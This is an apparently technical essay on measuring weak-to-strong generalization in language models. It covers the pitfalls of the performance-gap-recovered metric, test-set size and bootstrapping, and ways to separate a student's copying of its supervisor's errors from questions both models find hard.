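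**Scores above 1.** In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model supervised a 70-billion-parameter one on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The supervisor solved 74.8% of the problems, the ceiling model 80.36% and the best student 81.5%, for a PGR of 120.5%. Unless the student gained knowledge the ceiling model lacks, a PGR above 100% means that the ceiling was too low or the measurement was noisy. Noise would be enough to explain this result, because the student's lead over the ceiling model is about 15 problems out of 1,319, which is less than one standard error if we treat the two results as independent.

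**Ceilings below the supervisor.** A strong model trained on true labels can score lower than the supervisor. When Guo and Yang used Mistral-7B to supervise Llama3-8B, the supervisor scored 0.894 and the ceiling model 0.891 on the commonsense test HellaSwag. On an ethics test, they scored 0.894 and 0.865. Guo and Yang called PGR invalid in these cases and left it out. They were right to, because the formula still produces a number, but a misleading one. Their best student on HellaSwag scored 0.900, better than both other models, yet its PGR would have been about −2. A student trained with plain fine-tuning scored 0.866, worse than both, and would have had a PGR of about +9.

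The height of the ceiling depends on what the strong model learned in pretraining, not only on its size. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses a mathematical task in which a model must find one informative direction among a very large number of dimensions. A strong model that starts from random weights learns almost nothing about that direction, even with true labels, so it does worse than any supervisor with a fixed amount of useful knowledge. If the gap between ceiling and baseline is negative or close to zero, the pair of models is unsuitable for measuring PGR on that task, however good the student is.

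### Which baseline

The usual baseline is the supervisor's accuracy, but this can be ambiguous. In the earlier experiment with randomly flipped labels, the same student could score 0.55 or 0, depending on whether W was the accuracy before or after the flips. The baseline is also ambiguous when a student has several supervisors. In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a student on labels from five weak models and reported the average of the five PGRs. On a task of extracting details from spoken commands, this average was 0.67. It would be about 0.60 with only the best supervisor as the baseline, and 0.72 with only the worst. A vote among all five would arguably be a fairer baseline, because the models often made different mistakes and the student had access to all their answers.

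**The untrained student.** PGR compares the student with its supervisor, but it doesn't show whether training on the supervisor's labels improved the student. For that we need the student's zero-shot accuracy, which is its accuracy before any training on the task. Burns and colleagues made this comparison for chess puzzles. Their models could already solve some puzzles because they had seen many games during pretraining, all by fairly strong players. After training, large students with very weak supervisors sometimes scored below the zero-shot accuracy of a model of the same size.

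Suppose a supervisor solves 30% of chess puzzles, a strong model solves 50% with no training and 70% after training on true labels, and the student ends at 45%. The student's PGR is 0.15 / 0.40, or about 0.38, which is respectable for chess, even though it did better before training on the supervisor's labels. Replacing the supervisor's accuracy with the zero-shot accuracy in the formula gives −0.05 / 0.20 = −0.25. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used this zero-shot baseline for their "Recovery" percentages.

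Zero-shot accuracy can also mislead, because a model may know how to do a task and still fail if the prompt doesn't make the task clear. Burns and colleagues tried prompting on seven language tasks. Most models did poorly without training, but accuracy rose sharply for the largest ones. With five correctly labelled examples in the prompt, the largest models became competitive with fine-tuned models on many of the tasks. The untrained student is therefore a high baseline for large models and often a low one for small models. It takes so little work to measure that there is little reason to leave it out.

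**A strong model with a few true labels.** Somebody had to supply the true labels that trained the supervisor, and those labels could have trained the strong model directly. Dong and colleagues compare the two uses with what they call the outperforming ratio:

$$\text{outperforming ratio} = \frac{\text{error of the strong model trained on the few true labels}}{\text{error of the student}}$$

The errors are expected squared distances from the true answer. If the ratio is below 1, training the strong model directly is more accurate and cheaper.

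A student can have a good PGR and still fail this test. In the simple linear setting that Dong and colleagues analyse, each model relies on a limited number of features of the data, and the overlap between the two sets of features largely determines how much of the supervisor's error the student inherits. Take one of their set-ups, with 200 feature dimensions for the supervisor and 100 for the student. With 401 true labels and 10,000 labels from the supervisor, and ignoring the small errors that come from imperfect features, their formulas give these results (errors are multiples of the noise variance in the true labels):

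| | Overlap of 90 dimensions | Overlap of 10 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's error | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Error of strong model trained on 401 true labels | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Student's error | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Ceiling model's error | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| PGR, calculated from errors | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Outperforming ratio | 0.73 | 5.6 |

With the large overlap, the student closes more than half the gap, but training directly on the 401 true labels would have produced a better model. Dong and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations, where students with a large overlap beat their supervisors but not the directly trained model. With a small overlap and enough supervisor labels, students could beat both, although the directly trained model eventually did better as the number of true labels grew.

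The outperforming ratio matters less when the aim is to model people supervising an AI that knows more than they do, because true labels for the hardest questions may be impossible to get. But the ratio is a good check on claims that weak supervision is useful in practice today.

### Accuracy or ranking, median or mean

The area under the ROC curve (AUC), which EleutherAI used in place of accuracy, is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen "yes" item than to a randomly chosen "no" item. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 to two true statements and 0.7 and 0.6 to two false ones. With a cutoff of 0.5, it calls all four true, so its accuracy is 50%, but its AUC is 1 because it ranks both true statements above both false ones.

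AUC better measures whether a model can tell true statements from false ones, since a badly placed cutoff is easy to fix once a few correct labels are available. Accuracy better measures the answers a user would receive. It is also more useful for studying imitation, because the formula that splits S into R and E, and the lower bound on E that follows from it, hold for accuracy but not for AUC.

The replication by EleutherAI also shows why some datasets should be left out. On four of its 25 datasets (OpenBookQA and three ethics datasets), the supervisor, student and ceiling model all had an AUC above 0.999. The gap between supervisor and ceiling was therefore less than 0.001, and dividing by it would have turned tiny differences into enormous scores, so EleutherAI excluded all four. Such exclusions are safest when the rule depends only on W and C and researchers fix it before they see the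 students' results. Otherwise, they may be tempted to exclude datasets because the scores were bad.

Narrow gaps also make it hard to summarize many tasks in one number. When Guo and Yang used Llama2-7B to supervise Llama2-13B with plain fine-tuning, the student's PGRs on four tasks were 0.21, 0.39, 0.24 and −2.25. The median is 0.22 and the mean is −0.35. Burns and colleagues reported medians for their main language results, which prevents one extreme ratio from dominating. But the −2.25 reflects a real loss of accuracy as well as a small denominator. On that task, the ethics test, the student was 11.8 points less accurate than its supervisor, which readers couldn't tell from the median. Publishing the three accuracies for every task avoids the problem.

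The result of a statistical test can also depend on the summary used. The confidence loss won on 16 of 21 datasets. If only wins are counted and the two methods were equally good, it would win on at least 16 only about 1.3% of the time. But EleutherAI used tests that account for the size of the differences and got p-values of 0.135 for the mean and 0.079 for the median, presumably because the confidence loss did much worse on some of the other five datasets.

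### How many test questions

All three accuracies are estimates from a limited number of questions, and PGR inherits the error in each. Multiplying each accuracy's standard error by the matching derivative, and assuming the three errors are independent, gives

$$\text{SE(PGR)} \approx \frac{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2 + (1 - \text{PGR})^2\,\sigma_W^2 + \text{PGR}^2\,\sigma_C^2}}{C - W}$$

where σ² for an accuracy p on n questions is p(1 − p)/n. With 1,000 separate test questions for each model and accuracies of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, the standard error is about 0.055, so a 95% interval around the score of 0.5 runs from roughly 0.39 to 0.61. With accuracies of 0.88, 0.89 and 0.90, the score is again 0.5 but the standard error is about 0.61, and the interval covers everything from −0.7 to 1.7. Getting the standard error down to 0.05 would take around 1,200 questions per model in the first case and 147,000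 in the second.

By this formula, the difference between the two AlexNet students' PGRs is just under two standard errors, even with 10,000 test images. The 3.5-point difference in their accuracy is about five standard errors. The evidence that the ViT-B/8 student is more accurate is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it has the lower PGR.

Researchers normally test all three models on the same questions, which usually makes PGR more precise than the formula suggests. All three models tend to get easy questions right and hard ones wrong, so much of the luck in the choice of questions cancels out. In the extreme case, the student gets right everything the supervisor does, and the ceiling model gets right everything the student does. PGR is then the student's accuracy on the questions that the ceiling model gets right and the supervisor gets wrong. If the supervisor, student and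 ceiling model score 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 on 1,000 questions, the student gets 150 of those 300 questions right, and the standard error drops from 0.055 to 0.029. If they score 0.88, 0.89 and 0.90, it gets 10 of 20 right, and the standard error drops from 0.61 to 0.11, but PGR still depends on just 20 questions.

Real models don't nest this neatly, so the practical method is bootstrapping. A researcher draws a new test set of the same size at random from the old one, allowing repeats, and recalculates PGR. Doing this several thousand times shows how much the score varies. Each draw must keep the three models' answers to a question together, or the benefit of using the same questions is lost. It should also keep related items together, such as the yes-or-no items that Burns and colleagues made from each multiple-choice question, because they are not independent.

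Bootstrapping can show that a gap is too small to give a reliable PGR, but it can't fix the problem. The standard-error formula assumes that the denominator, C − W, barely changes from one sample to the next. If the supervisor and ceiling model have true accuracies of 0.88 and 0.90, and each is tested on a separate set of 1,000 questions, the ceiling model would score no higher than the supervisor about 8% of the time. As the measured gap approaches zero, PGR tends towards plus or minus infinity, and a symmetric error bar can't describe that.

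It's often better to compare scores without calculating PGR. When C exceeds W, PGR is positive exactly when S exceeds W, which can be tested using the questions that only one of the two models, student or supervisor, got right. The same paired test can compare two students of the same supervisor. Neither test needs a ceiling model.

PGR can be very unstable when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is small, as in Guo and Yang's GSM8K results. With Mistral-7B supervising Llama3-8B, the supervisor solved 11.6% of the problems and the ceiling model 12.6%, a gap of about 13 problems on a test of 1,319. Each additional problem the student solved therefore raised its PGR by about 0.08. Plain fine-tuning gave the student 9.2% accuracy and a PGR of −2.43, while one of their improved methods gave it 12.4% accuracy and a PGR of 0.85.

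**A subset against the full test.** Shi and colleagues examined this problem directly. They had evaluated their methods on MATH500, a sample of 500 problems from a harder mathematics test, and were concerned that it might be too small. They therefore tested 13 of their students again on the full set of about 5,000 problems:

| | MATH500 | Full test |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's accuracy | 11.4% | 9.34% |
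| Ceiling model's accuracy | 19.6% | 20.12% |
| PGR of first student | 119.5% | 98.5% |
| PGR of second student | 100.0% | 76.4% |
| Students above 100%, out of 13 | 7 | 3 |

Shi and colleagues concluded that MATH500 was a reliable substitute. It is reliable enough for coarse comparisons, since the students that did better on one test mostly did better on the other, but the scores themselves are less reliable than that conclusion suggests. Seven students appeared to beat the ceiling model on MATH500, and only three did on the larger test. By the independent formula, the standard error for the second student is about 0.31, or 31 points, on MATH500, so a fall of 24 points is not surprising.

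They attributed the lower scores to the supervisor's lower accuracy on the full test. The derivative rules this out for the second student, because a lower baseline raises any PGR below 1. That student's own accuracy fell from 19.6% to 17.58%, which more than accounts for its lower score.

Results also vary between training runs, and a larger test doesn't remove that variation. Cui and colleagues trained each student three times with different random seeds. On science questions, with OPT-1.3B as the supervisor and a gap of 0.20, the student's accuracy varied by ±0.005 and its PGR by ±0.026. On the spoken-command task, the same supervisor left a gap of only 0.083, and the student's score varied by ±0.059, giving a PGR of −0.07 ± 0.72. These ranges cover only the student's training. Retraining the supervisor and the ceiling model would probably widen them.

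### Mistaken verdicts about the reporter

If the ceiling model is undertrained, a student that imitates its supervisor can get a perfect PGR. The student that imitated the careless rater had an accuracy of 0.90 and a PGR of 0.86 against a ceiling of 0.95. With a ceiling of 0.90, its PGR would have been 1, although it corrected none of the rater's systematic errors. A student that learned the truth can also look like an imitator if the ceiling model has extra advantages. The direct translator had learned 85% of the answers and had a PGR of 0.71 against the ceiling of 0.95. If the ceiling model reached 0.95 only because it had more data, the missing 0.29 looks like imitation but comes from answers the student never learned.

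Comparing the trained student with the untrained one guards against crediting the supervisor with what the model could already do. If a student's accuracy is 0.75 both before and after training, it may have learned very little from its supervisor, either about the truth or about the supervisor's habits, even if its PGR is positive. A student that ends up below its zero-shot accuracy has lost more correct answers than it gained during training. This is a warning sign of imitation, though poor training could have the same effect.

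If the gap between the baseline and the ceiling is narrow, chance alone can make it look as if the student learned the truth or as if it copied its supervisor. A median over many tasks can also hide a single task on which the student copied its supervisor's mistakes, and that task might be the most important one.

R, E and agreement don't involve the ceiling model, so a badly chosen ceiling can't distort them. Their precision still depends on the size of the test, especially for E, which uses only the questions that the supervisor gets wrong. A supervisor with an accuracy of 0.88 gets only 120 of 1,000 questions wrong, and an E of 0.5 measured on those 120 has a standard error of nearly 0.05.

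## Splitting the test set by whether the supervisor was right

The most direct alternative to PGR is to report R and E separately. This takes almost no extra work, because the researcher has already tested the supervisor and the student on questions with known answers.

### Making the split

1. Save the supervisor's answer to every test question, next to the student's answer and the true one. If the supervisor gives probabilities, round each to "yes" or "no".
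2. Divide the questions into those the supervisor got right and those it got wrong.
3. Calculate the student's accuracy on each part. The results are R and E. Report the number of questions in each part too, since the second part is often small.

The test questions should be new to the student, because it has already seen the supervisor's answers to the questions in its training set.

An exact copy of the supervisor has R = 1 and E = 0. A truthful student scores 1 on both if it can answer every question, and 0.9 on both if it can answer only 90% of the questions in each part. Questions the supervisor gets wrong tend to be harder for the student too, so a truthful but imperfect student will usually have a lower E than R.

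The supervisor's accuracy is zero by construction on the questions it got wrong, so there is no point in comparing E with that accuracy. A student no more accurate overall than its supervisor will still beat it on those questions and lose to it on the rest, as long as the two make different mistakes. E is therefore hard to interpret without R.

*Multistage Collaborative Knowledge Distillation from a Large Language Model* (2023) gives an example from a task where each output gets a graded score instead of a mark of right or wrong. The researchers trained a student on 4,000 examples labelled by a large language model, then divided new sentences into the half on which this teacher scored best and the half on which it scored worst. With enough training data, the student beat the teacher on the worst half and nearly matched it on the best half. If the student had only made different mistakes from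 the teacher's, it would have lost about as much on the best half as it gained on the worst.

The theory by Lang and colleagues uses the same division but adds a third group for questions the teacher doesn't answer. For example, a teacher might label a review as positive if it contains the word "incredible", as negative if it contains "horrible", and otherwise not at all. A student that only counts words can copy these rules exactly. It would then have R = 1 and E = 0 on the labelled reviews and would have to guess on the others.

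The theory also divides each true class separately, which is good practice in experiments because a student can raise its E just by favouring one answer. Suppose a test has 500 items whose true answer is "yes" and 500 whose true answer is "no". The supervisor wrongly says "yes" to 300 items and wrongly says "no" to 100. A student that always says "no" has an E of 0.75 without knowing anything. Its low R of 0.33 is a warning sign, but a milder bias would be harder to notice. Reporting E separately for items whose true answer is "yes" (here 0) and "no" (here 1) shows the bias.

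### Recovering E from published figures

Papers that don't report E sometimes report agreement, and for yes-or-no questions that is enough to calculate it. The student agrees with the supervisor when both are right, which happens on a share W·R of the test set, and when both are wrong, which happens on a share (1 − W)(1 − E). So

$$G = W \cdot R + (1 - W)(1 - E)$$

The student's accuracy is S = W·R + (1 − W)·E. Subtracting G from S removes the term with R and leaves S − G = (1 − W)(2E − 1), which rearranges to

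$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left[1 + \frac{S - G}{1 - W}\right]$$

Adding S and G instead removes E and gives

$$R = \frac{1}{2}\left[1 + \frac{S + G - 1}{W}\right]$$

The cautious student from the earlier table had W = 0.60, S = 0.75 and G = 0.79. Then (S − G) / 0.40 = −0.04 / 0.40 = −0.1, so E = ½ × 0.9 = 0.45. The other formula gives R = ½ × (1 + 0.54 / 0.60) = 0.95. Both match the table.

Rounding can make E inaccurate when the supervisor makes few errors. If S and G are each rounded to the nearest percentage point, the difference between them can be off by up to one point. That changes E by at most about 0.01 when W is 0.60, but by up to 0.10 when W is 0.95. The formula also works on means over several tasks, giving an average E weighted by the supervisor's error rate on each task, but it doesn't work on medians.

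The equation for S − G implies that agreement is lower than accuracy exactly when E is above one half, that is, when the student corrects more than half of its supervisor's errors. When the supervisor is right, the student is right only if it agrees, so those questions add equally to S and G. The difference comes entirely from the questions the supervisor gets wrong, where each of the student's answers adds to either S or G.

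Agreement, G, is above the supervisor's accuracy, W, when the student repeats more of the supervisor's mistakes than it adds of its own. If the student's mistakes had nothing to do with the supervisor's, R and E would be equal, and G would be below W for any supervisor better than chance and any student that makes mistakes. A G above W therefore shows that the two models' mistakes are related, but not why.

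*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student outperforms its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree, with both quantities measured by the distance between probability distributions. With yes-or-no accuracy, the student's gain cannot exceed the share of questions on which the two disagree, and it equals that share only if every disagreement is a correction (R = 1).

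### Tasks with many possible answers

On a yes-or-no question, a student that fails to correct the supervisor's error automatically repeats it. The share of errors repeated is always 1 − E, whether the student was copying or just didn't know the answer. With more possible answers, the student can be wrong in its own way, and the difference is informative. Here are two students on 400 four-option questions that the supervisor got wrong:

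| Student's answer | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 180 | 180 |
| The supervisor's wrong answer | 200 | 70 |
| A different wrong answer | 20 | 150 |

Both students have an E of 0.45. A student that picked at random among the three wrong options would match the supervisor on about 73 of its 220 mistakes. Student B is close to that number, so its mistakes look unrelated to the supervisor's. Student A matches the supervisor on 200, which suggests copying, unless each question had one very tempting wrong option.

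The formulas for recovering R and E fail here because two published totals can't determine three unknown rates. Researchers have to publish the split, and they have to count two models as agreeing only when both give the same answer. A common measure of similarity between models, called error consistency, treats two models as agreeing whenever both are wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that two models that are always wrong in different ways would count as perfectly consistent. Their measure counts a match only when both models favour the same option.

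Mathematics problems are better still, since a wrong answer can be almost any number. When Shi and colleagues had Llama 3 models solve GSM8K problems, plain fine-tuning gave a PGR of only 7%. The supervisor had answered each question ten times, and keeping only its more consistent answers raised the PGR to 99%. They attribute the low first score to overfitting on wrong labels, which is plausible, but the accuracies alone can't confirm it. Counting how often the student gave the supervisor's exact wrong number would be a much stronger test.

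Burns and colleagues lost some of this information when they turned multiple-choice datasets into yes-or-no items. They kept it in their chess task, because the student had to name a move and most positions allow many legal moves.

### What the 2023 students copied

Burns and colleagues found that students trained with plain fine-tuning agreed with their supervisors at consistently high rates, often noticeably higher than the supervisors' accuracy, in the language tasks, chess and reward modelling. The students were therefore repeating a good number of their supervisors' errors. Chess gives the strongest evidence of this, because repeating an error there meant choosing the same wrong move.

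Larger students agreed with their supervisors less. On the language tasks and reward modelling, Burns and colleagues split the questions by whether the supervisor was right, and found that the decline was especially strong where the supervisor was wrong. Agreement also declined when they measured it with cross-entropy, which accounts for the models' confidence, instead of counting matching answers. They had not expected the decline, since the larger students had more capacity to fit the supervisors' labels and were trained to do so. They suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data.

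The result is encouraging, but on yes-or-no tasks it is less independent of accuracy than it sounds. When the supervisor is wrong, a student that doesn't repeat the error must be right, and one would expect a larger model to be right more often. Lower agreement also isn't always an improvement. In chess, with the smallest supervisors, larger students agreed with their supervisors less often but solved roughly the same share of puzzles.

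The auxiliary confidence loss, which lets a student keep answers that contradict the labels, substantially reduced agreement on the language tasks. Most of the reduction was on examples the supervisor got wrong, where disagreement is desirable. In a few settings where the method worked best, agreement fell below the student's own accuracy. By the formula above, those students corrected more than half of their supervisors' errors. Burns and colleagues describe them as fitting the true concept better than they fit the labels they were trained on.

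Later results with the confidence loss are harder to interpret because they lack the split. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, GPT-2 supervised a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. On the science questions of SciQ, the confidence loss raised PGR from 46% to 61%. The student's accuracy was 82.2% against the supervisor's 64.7%, so it must have corrected at least 49% of the supervisor's errors (17.5 points out of 35.3). On the reading-comprehension questions of BoolQ, PGR fell from 4% to −11%. The student may have copied more of the supervisor's errors, which would lower E, or become confident in its own mistakes and replaced more of the supervisor's right answers with them, which would lower R. These two problems would call for opposite remedies.

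### Errors learned during training

A researcher can make the same split at several points during training to see when a student picks up its supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues saw accuracy rise and then fall when the gap between the models was large, but usually rise throughout when the gap was small. In reward modelling, stopping each student when its accuracy on true labels peaked typically added about 5 percentage points to PGR.

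On the language tasks, stopping training when the student was most accurate on the true labels gained about 15 points over training to the end, and about 10 points over stopping when the student best matched the supervisor's labels on held-out questions. The student therefore predicted its supervisor and the truth best at different points in training. With the confidence loss, the benefit of stopping by true labels shrank to roughly 5 points. Burns and colleagues note that the best accuracies may be slightly overstated, since choosing the highest of several noisy measurements favours lucky ones.

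Falling accuracy alone doesn't show that a student is learning errors. Suppose the cautious student is at its peak and further training lowers S from 0.75 to 0.72. Two quite different things could have happened:

| | S | G | R | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the peak | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Later, if agreement has risen | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.375 |
| Later, if agreement has fallen | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

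If agreement has risen by three points, the whole loss in accuracy comes from questions the supervisor got wrong. On a 1,000-question test, the student now repeats 30 errors that it used to correct. If agreement has fallen by three points, the student corrects as many errors as before but gets 30 more questions wrong that the supervisor got right, which looks like ordinary bad training.

Theory supports the idea that students learn the truth first. Oh and colleagues prove that, with abundant data, their student at some point in training fits every correctly labelled training example while its overall training loss is still large. They add that when the training set is finite, the student can beat its teacher without stopping early.

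The best time to stop training may differ from one part of a task to another. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) analyses simple networks in which the student learns each component of the target at its own speed and absorbs the teacher's random error more slowly. The best stopping times for different components can conflict. If the teacher couldn't represent a component, improvement is limited whatever the stopping time. A student stopped at the peak of its average accuracy may therefore have already learned some kinds of error.

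Forgetting could also explain a fall in E. In the setting of *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the student has a difficult skill from pretraining that its teacher lacks, and too much training on the teacher's labels can make it lose that skill. E would then fall because the teacher's errors tend to be on questions that need the skill. A task with many possible answers could help distinguish forgetting from imitation, because a student that had only forgotten would often give wrong answers that differ from the teacher's.

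### Newer measurements

Few recent papers report accuracy on the supervisor's errors, but Goel and colleagues do. They trained students of 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from models of 1 to 3 billion, using the confidence loss. This gave 12 pairs of models, which they tested on 15 of the language tasks from 2023. They divided the test questions by whether the supervisor was right and also by whether the ceiling model was right. The shares in this table follow from their average accuracies:

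| Test questions | Share of test set | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor wrong, ceiling model right | 10.0% | 71.9% |
| Both wrong | 10.8% | about 12% |
| Supervisor right, ceiling model wrong | 2.9% | 42.2% |

On average, the supervisors scored 79.2%, the students 82.5% and the ceiling models 86.3%, for a PGR of 0.46. Combining the first two rows gives an E of roughly 0.41 and an R of roughly 0.93. The students thus repeated more than half of their supervisors' errors, but about three-quarters of the repeated errors were on questions that the ceiling models also got wrong. The ceiling models' own E was only about 0.48, so an E below one half is not a sign of imitation on its own.

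Goel and colleagues attribute the 42.2% in the last row to knowledge that the student gained from its supervisor, since the ceiling model lacked that knowledge. Some of the 42.2% may be luck, because two training runs of the same model rarely fail on exactly the same questions.

A high E also means less when researchers have removed wrong labels before training. The filter built by Uzunoğlu and colleagues produced a general-knowledge training set in which 98% of the supervisor's labels were right. A student trained on such a set has seen few errors it could copy. If it does well on questions the unfiltered supervisor gets wrong, that is good evidence that the filter works, but it doesn't show that the student would resist errors in its labels.

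### Different errors behind the same E

E averages over all of the supervisor's errors. In the earlier 10,000-question example, the student that perfectly imitated a careless rater has an E of 0.75, although it corrects none of the rater's systematic errors. Its R is 1, so it agrees with the rater at a rate of 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.70, far below its accuracy of 0.90. By the standard that Burns and colleagues applied to their best students, this imitator would also count as fitting the truth better than its labels.

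## Telling imitation from shared difficulty

A low E could mean that the student copied its supervisor's mistakes, or that both models found the same questions hard.

### A dispute over 28 points of error

Readers of the 2023 results disagreed about this in the comments on *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a fictional dialogue about AI alignment on the forum LessWrong. One character points out that neural networks can learn to recognise handwritten digits from labels that are mostly wrong, as long as the right label is slightly more common than any single wrong one, and asks why biased human ratings shouldn't also do only modest damage. One commenter was similarly optimistic and cited the weak-to-strong experiments, where larger students kept improving on labels from the same supervisor. A sceptical commenter replied that the danger is in cases where the most common label is wrong,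 and tried to estimate from Burns and colleagues' graphs how much of the student's error came from learning such mistakes.

By the sceptic's rough reading, the supervisor was right about 60% of the time on the language tasks, and the student agreed with it on 90% of the questions the supervisor got right and 70% of those it got wrong (W = 0.60, R = 0.90 and E = 0.30). On 1,000 questions, this student misses 60 that the supervisor gets right and 280 that the supervisor gets wrong, for an error rate of 34%. The sceptic attributed 28 of the 34 points to "overfitting to weak supervision" and only 6 to the student "just being dumb". If so, copying was already the main cause of the student's errors.

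The optimist answered that larger students agree less with the supervisor's errors, so they seem to learn to ignore them. A third commenter objected to the sceptic's arithmetic. Blaming copying for all 28 points assumes, without reason, that a student that copied nothing would correctly answer all 400 questions the supervisor got wrong. The two models would make some of the same mistakes even if both had trained on true labels, because some questions are harder than others and the models share traits. If the two are the same size, a strong model trained on true labels is nearly identical to the supervisor, so hardly any of the shared errors can be due to copying.

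This objection also weakens the optimist's answer. A larger model makes fewer mistakes of every kind, so its agreement with the supervisor's errors can fall even while copying lowers its accuracy more. Suppose a small student corrects 20% of the supervisor's errors and would have corrected 25% with true labels, while a large student corrects 40% and would have corrected 80%. Agreement on the errors falls from 80% to 60%, but the reduction in corrections from training on weak labels grows from 5 percentage points to 40.

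### The ceiling model's score on the same questions

The missing measurement is E*, the ceiling model's accuracy on the questions the supervisor gets wrong. The ceiling model never saw the supervisor's labels, so it can't have copied them. Its errors on these questions give an estimate of how many a model of that kind would miss even without those labels.

If E* is 0.75, the ceiling model misses 100 of the 400 questions, and those misses account for about 10 of the 28 disputed points. If E* is 0.35, it misses 260, which account for about 26 points. The student's answers are the same in both cases, but the sceptic would be largely right if E* is 0.75 and largely wrong if it is 0.35.

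E* also gives a version of PGR for these questions alone. The supervisor's accuracy on them is zero by construction, the student's is E and the ceiling model's is E*, so

$$\text{PGR on supervisor errors} = \frac{E - 0}{E^* - 0} = \frac{E}{E^*}$$

The table compares the two cases, assuming that R*, the ceiling model's accuracy where the supervisor is right, is 0.95.

| | E* = 0.75 | E* = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
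| Ceiling model's accuracy, C | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| PGR on the whole test | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| E/E* | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| Student's shortfall where the supervisor is wrong, E* − E | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Student's shortfall where the supervisor is right, R* − R | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The last two rows help to distinguish copying from ordinary bad training. With E* = 0.35, the student is 5 points worse than the ceiling model on both groups of questions, as expected if it had just learned the task slightly less well. With E* = 0.75, its shortfall is nine times as large on the questions the supervisor gets wrong as on those it gets right. A difference this large would be hard to explain without the supervisor's errors, even though poor training might do more damage on hard questions than on easy ones.

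E/E* equals ordinary PGR if neither the student nor the ceiling model ever misses a question that the supervisor gets right. Otherwise the two can differ a lot, because E/E* doesn't count the questions that the supervisor gets right and the student gets wrong. Like E, it is only useful alongside R and R*.

Even when a paper doesn't report E*, its published accuracies put a lower limit on it. The reasoning that gave a lower bound on E also applies to the ceiling model:

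$$E^* \geq \frac{C - W}{1 - W}$$

Without further assumptions, W = 0.60 and C = 0.87 imply that E* is at least 0.675, so shared difficulty can explain at most 13 of the 28 points. The third commenter noted that the 2023 paper shows the ceiling models' performance in a separate graph, not in the graphs of agreement.

The totals can still mislead, because they don't show whether the student and the ceiling model miss the same questions. With E* = 0.75, the ceiling model correctly answers at least 180, and possibly all, of the 280 questions that the student and supervisor both miss. A researcher who has the models' individual answers can count the exact number.

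Goel and colleagues published the averages needed for such a count, from the experiment that divided test questions by whether the supervisor and the ceiling model were right. Their students had an average error rate of 17.5%. About 12.3 of those percentage points came from questions the supervisor also got wrong. Under the sceptic's method, all of them would count as copying, but the ceiling models were right on questions that made up only 2.8 of the 12.3 points. E/E* was about 0.85, compared with an ordinary PGR of 0.46.

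These were newer models trained with the auxiliary confidence loss, so the result doesn't establish what the 2023 students did with plain fine-tuning. But it does show that the sceptic's method can overestimate the harm from copying by a factor of more than four. The students still showed a mild sign of copying, since they fell short of the ceiling models by about 7 points where the supervisor was wrong and 3 points where it was right.

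The control can't distinguish haphazard errors from systematic ones. The pure imitator of the careless rater had an E of 0.75. If the ceiling model is 95% accurate on every group of questions, the imitator's E/E* is 0.79, which looks respectable even though the imitator corrects none of the rater's systematic errors.

### Overlap beyond chance

Another approach is to ask whether two models make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. Some agreement is unavoidable. Two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate on yes-or-no questions will agree on 82% of them, because both are right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. Goel and colleagues correct for this with a measure called CAPA, short for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement:

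$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here c_obs is the agreement between the two models, and c_exp is the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracies as these two. κ is 0 when the models agree as often as independent ones would, positive when they agree more often, up to a maximum of 1, and negative when they agree less often.

CAPA takes account of the models' confidence. For each question, it multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option and adds up the results. If one model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.7, their agreement on that question is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. To calculate c_exp, Goel and colleagues use each model's average probability for the right answer in place of its accuracy, and assume that independent models spread the rest evenly over the wrong options. When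 the models simply answer yes or no, c_obs is the agreement G, and for a student and its supervisor

$$c_{\text{exp}} = W \cdot S + (1 - W)(1 - S)$$

The student in the forum dispute has S = 0.66 and G = 0.82. Independent models with accuracies of 0.60 and 0.66 would agree on about 53% of questions, so κ is (0.82 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53), or about 0.62. This doesn't prove heavy copying, because in the case where E* is 0.35, the ceiling model's κ with the supervisor is 0.63, though it never saw the supervisor's labels. Where E* is 0.75, the ceiling model's κ is only 0.23, so the student's 0.62 is a reason to suspect copying.

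**Supervisors err mostly on hard questions.** CAPA corrects for the models' accuracy but not for difficulty, because its baseline of independent models assumes that each model is equally likely to fail on every question. Suppose a 1,000-question test is half easy and half hard. Two models trained on true labels each get 95% of the easy questions and 60% of the hard ones right, and their mistakes are independent within each half. The first model makes 225 errors, 200 of them on hard questions. The second model is therefore 64% accurate on the questions the first gets wrong and 81% accurate on those it gets right. Their κ is 0.18, although neither model learned from the other.

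An E below R or a κ above 0 therefore needs a comparison with the ceiling model before it can count as evidence of imitation.

### What similarity predicted

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to study why weak-to-strong training helps more on some tasks than others. They tested 12 pairs of models on each of 15 tasks. Before the student trained on its supervisor's labels, they measured how similar the two models' answers were on a separate set of questions. After training, they measured how much the student's accuracy had improved.

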